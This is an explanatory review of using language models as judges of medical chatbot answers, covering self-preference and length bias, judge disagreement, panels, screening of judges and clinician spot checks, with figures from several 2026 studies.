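### Replies to 157 messages about prostate cancer

Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, compared a bot's replies to patients with the ones that a Mayo Clinic care team had actually sent. The bot ran on GPT-4 and could read the patients' records. Three clinicians scored the replies on four criteria without knowing who had written them, and four language models then did the same with the same rubric. These are the models' average totals out of 20, with the clinicians' verdict below:

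| Rater | Bot | Care team | Bot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |
| GPT-4 | 17.70 | 19.45 | −1.75 |
| Three clinicians | Better on empathy | Better on completeness, correctness and clarity | – |

The GPT-4 row contradicts the paper's text, which reports that all four judges favoured the bot, so the row's two numbers are probably swapped. The clinicians also found that the bot's replies more often needed major editing or were unusable.

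Hao and colleagues suspect that the judges recognise and prefer text written by language models, and that GPT-4 particularly prefers its own. Length can't explain the result, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the team's averaged 132. A judge's preference for its own text doesn't explain it well either. GPT-4o comes from the same company as the bot's model, but it favoured the bot by no more than Gemini or Llama did. Even GPT-4 would favour the bot by only 1.75 if its numbers were swapped.

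The remaining explanations are that the models have similar preferences or that their replies are better. The clinicians' blind ratings are evidence against the second explanation, but these clinicians worked in the same specialty at the same clinic and may share the care team's habits. The team sometimes answered only the most urgent question and asked the patient to call about the rest. A colleague would understand why, but a judge that sees only the text would rate the reply as incomplete.

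Two comparisons would tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | The same answer, scored by its own model and by other models | Model-written and human-written answers, scored by judges and by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Its own model scores it higher | Mainly the model that wrote the answers favours them |
| Shared taste | Scores are similar | All the judges favour the model-written answers, but clinicians don't |
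| Better text | Scores are similar | Judges and clinicians favour the same answers |

A developer could also have a model rewrite the care team's replies in its own style and ask clinicians to confirm that the medical content hadn't changed. If the judges scored the rewritten replies higher than the originals, the increase would be due to style.

### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

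Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made the first of these comparisons. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model

All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest self-preference, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Both ranks are for the same answers, so this measure doesn't mistake better writing for self-preference.

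Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers would have been a misleading measure of its bias toward them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. Qwen 3.5 preferred its own answer only 30.2% of the time, yet it ranked its answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

Hiding the authors' names does not fix self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, which they can do without recognising its author. *The Unreliable Judges* compared six models with 71 human experts. The models strongly preferred their own text, although neither group could reliably tell human answers from AI ones.

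Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so it isn't clear whether Sol or the other judges ranked Sol's answers more accurately. The questions also came from physicians, not patients.

Self-preference may arise from familiar wording, or because a model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges as when it writes. A model that treats antibiotics as routine after a head injury could write Answer B and then approve it without favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that self-preference is hard to separate from other effects of an experiment's design.

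Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them using programming tasks, where software can check whether an answer works. They calculated:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failed answers is lenient, but its ratio is 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20. When the researchers grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

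On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was lower, at 1.54. It scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high, after allowing for its general strictness, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high. The two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Each judge was compared with a majority vote of five other judges, so these figures don't show how far its judgments were from physicians' judgments.

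Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise bad behaviour and for criteria about emergency referrals. Wrongly passing an answer on these criteria could hurt a patient more than doing so on tone.

### Longer answers

Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they accounted for which model wrote it. This may be because longer answers contain more useful information. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment from *The Unreliable Judges* that is better evidence of bias. Some judges still gave long answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions.

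The bias toward longer answers isn't always large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an effect of less than 0.011 across its judges when they compared pairs of answers under a single rubric. Physicians may also confuse length with quality, so a judge that matches their scores may still have the bias.

A developer can test whether a judge rewards length by padding an answer. Suppose Answer A also said, "Pneumonia affects the lungs, so the infection was in her lungs." This adds nothing, so its completeness score shouldn't rise. If it does, the developer should give the judge clearer instructions about repetition or compare only answers of similar length.

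### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how they apply the same rating scale. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score two chatbots that coach dental hygiene students. For correctness, one chatbot averaged 0.73 out of 1 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.95 with Granite 4.2. No judge scored the two chatbots more than 0.036 apart, so the choice of judge affected the score about six times as much as the choice of chatbot.

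This matters most when there is a pass mark. The usual remedy is to have clinicians score a sample and then adjust the judge's pass mark until it passes about the same answers as they do. This won't work for a judge like Granite, which gave over 80% of answers full marks for correctness, because a pass mark can't separate answers with the same score.

### One error, several scores

Human raters who dislike one thing about an answer often mark it down on everything else, which psychologists call the halo effect. One clinician in the Mayo study said it was hard to give an answer any positive marks if even a third of it was wrong.

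The asthma answer in which GPT-4o found an error that reviewers had missed may show the same thing in a judge. Krolik, Mahal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation*, report that the answer listed benzonatate, a cough suppressant, among a patient's asthma drugs. GPT-4o took a point off each of the scores for correctness, hallucination and completeness, citing benzonatate each time. The first two deductions are reasonable, but an extra drug can't make a list less complete. The list did omit several drugs that were in the reference answer, so the completeness deduction was probably right, but GPT-4o gave the wrong reason for it.

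Scoring each criterion with a separate prompt should limit this, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default. However, separate prompts take more computation, and Pombal and colleagues found, in a test of whether answers followed instructions, slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time.

It also helps to specify which criterion each fault counts under. In their prompt for correctness, DeShong and colleagues instruct the judge to count minor omissions under completeness, unless they make the remaining advice misleading.

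### Judges that reach opposite conclusions

In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models write 29,256 answers to simulated mental health patients of different genders and races, who wrote in different styles. Three judge models then labelled whether each answer recommended managing symptoms at home, seeing a medical professional, or getting tests or a specialist. The average kappa between judges was only 0.118. The table gives percentage agreement for two of these labels, with kappa in brackets.

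| Judges | Manage at home | Tests or specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% (0.00) | 97.6% (0.00) |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% (0.00) | 96.2% (0.00) |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% (0.48) | 96.2% (0.38) |

All three judges labelled nearly every answer "no" for tests or a specialist, so the high percentages in that column mean little.

The choice of judge could also reverse a conclusion. According to OLMo's judgments, one model recommended seeing a professional more often when patients left out details than when they gave them, but according to Qwen's, it did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, which is possible because significance tests account for chance variation in the sample of answers but not for a judge's consistent errors.

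For the treatment labels, Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race. That is weak evidence of fairness, because a poor judge hides real differences. If a judge makes mistakes equally often for both groups:

measured difference = true difference × (share of real recommendations it detects − share of other answers it wrongly labels as recommendations)

A judge's errors can hide a difference in how a chatbot treats two groups of patients. Suppose a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor to 80% of men and 70% of women with the same symptoms. A judge that detects 90% of recommendations and wrongly labels 20% of other answers as recommendations, for both men and women, would measure a gap of 7 points instead of 10. If it labelled 99% of recommendations and 97% of other answers as recommendations, it would measure a gap of only 0.2 points. Llama labelled nearly every answer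 as recommending a visit, and the judges in the Rwandan study gave almost every answer a perfect score on demographic bias. If a judge's error rates differ between groups, it can also create a gap where none exists.

These judges were small open models, and stronger ones would probably agree more. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how far they agree. Doing this would have revealed the contradiction about writing style, but not which judge was right.

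### Panels of judges

Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 20% of bad answers. A majority vote wrongly passes only 10.4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they all make the same mistakes.

Genovese and colleagues describe a panel of smaller models that cost less than GPT-4 and agreed with people more closely on one set of general-knowledge questions (kappa 0.91 versus 0.84). But in a study of patient-record summaries, single judges that reasoned step by step or had extra training did better than the panels. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

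A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member. In Ansari and colleagues' study, including a model's own judge among the eight improves the model's average rank by about 0.15 places (1.22 ÷ 8). Excluding that judge removes this remaining bias, so there is little reason to let a model vote on its own answers.

A panel of judges can't correct a preference that all its members share. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama would all have picked the Mayo bot, and a developer might have taken their agreement as strong evidence that patients would get better replies. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their verdicts are not fully independent. A single judge's consistency is even weaker evidence that its verdicts are right. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were highly repeatable but severely biased by the order of the answers.

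### Examples and scoring guidance

Giving Krolik and colleagues' GPT-4o judge ten scored examples and written guidance roughly halved its average error, to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. The error for hallucination fell from 1.54 to 0.65, but the error for completeness fell only from 1.19 to 0.90. It is easier to write guidance on how much an invented drug matters than to list everything that future answers might leave out.

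The gain may partly reflect one reviewer's preferences, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with a single human reviewer and based the guidance on the medical team's feedback. An error of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a judge that gave every answer full marks. Examples in the prompt have made GPT-4o worse at another medical task, so developers need to test each new prompt on answers they didn't use to write it.

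### Screening judges without clinicians

DeShong and colleagues developed a way to reject bad judges before paying experts. The judges scored 1,200 answers on seven criteria. The researchers checked these scores for obvious faults and compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with three judges that could run on local hardware. They also tested whether judges favoured their own model family and whether the choice of judge changed which chatbot scored better.

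Screening found several problems that average scores would have hidden:

- One chatbot had 35 answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated, unrelated or made-up text at the end. Granite's relevance score for these answers hardly fell.
- GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets of answers.
- GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag a hallucination in 39 answers. The next highest number was 15.

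GPT-6.1 Sol also scored the 35 faulty answers slightly higher on completeness than the others. DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure, but that is debatable because the useful feedback usually came before the nonsense and could still have been complete.

The test showed no clear favouritism towards a judge's own model family, but it could have missed a small effect. A majority vote would have discarded all 39 flags that only GPT-6.1 Sol raised, although screening could not determine whether they were false alarms or real errors that four other judges had missed.

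The comparison with Claude and GPT has a similar weakness. A local judge passes if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, so a judge that detected errors both of them missed could fail. Claude also wrote the reference answers, and no expert had checked them. Screening can therefore show that a judge is broken, erratic or unusual, but not that its scores are correct. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose expert grading as the last stage, but they haven't done it yet.

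### Having clinicians check a sample

Clinicians need to check some answers that all the judges passed, as well as those the judges disagree on. If they checked only the disputed answers, they would miss the errors that all the judges make.

The sample also has to be large enough to include rare dangerous answers. If 1% of the passed answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 answers, the chance falls to about 5%.

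Clinicians should ideally score the answers before seeing the judge's scores. Krolik and colleagues cut the time needed to evaluate 94 answers from six hours to 35 minutes by having a medical professional review GPT-4o's scores, but a reviewer in a hurry may accept a plausible score without rereading the answer. DeShong and colleagues plan to hide the judges' scores from their experts.

It helps to try the rubric on a few answers before a large check. The Mayo clinicians did this twice and found, for example, that they disagreed on whether correctness meant factual accuracy or matching what they would recommend themselves. They rewrote the rubric before grading all the replies.
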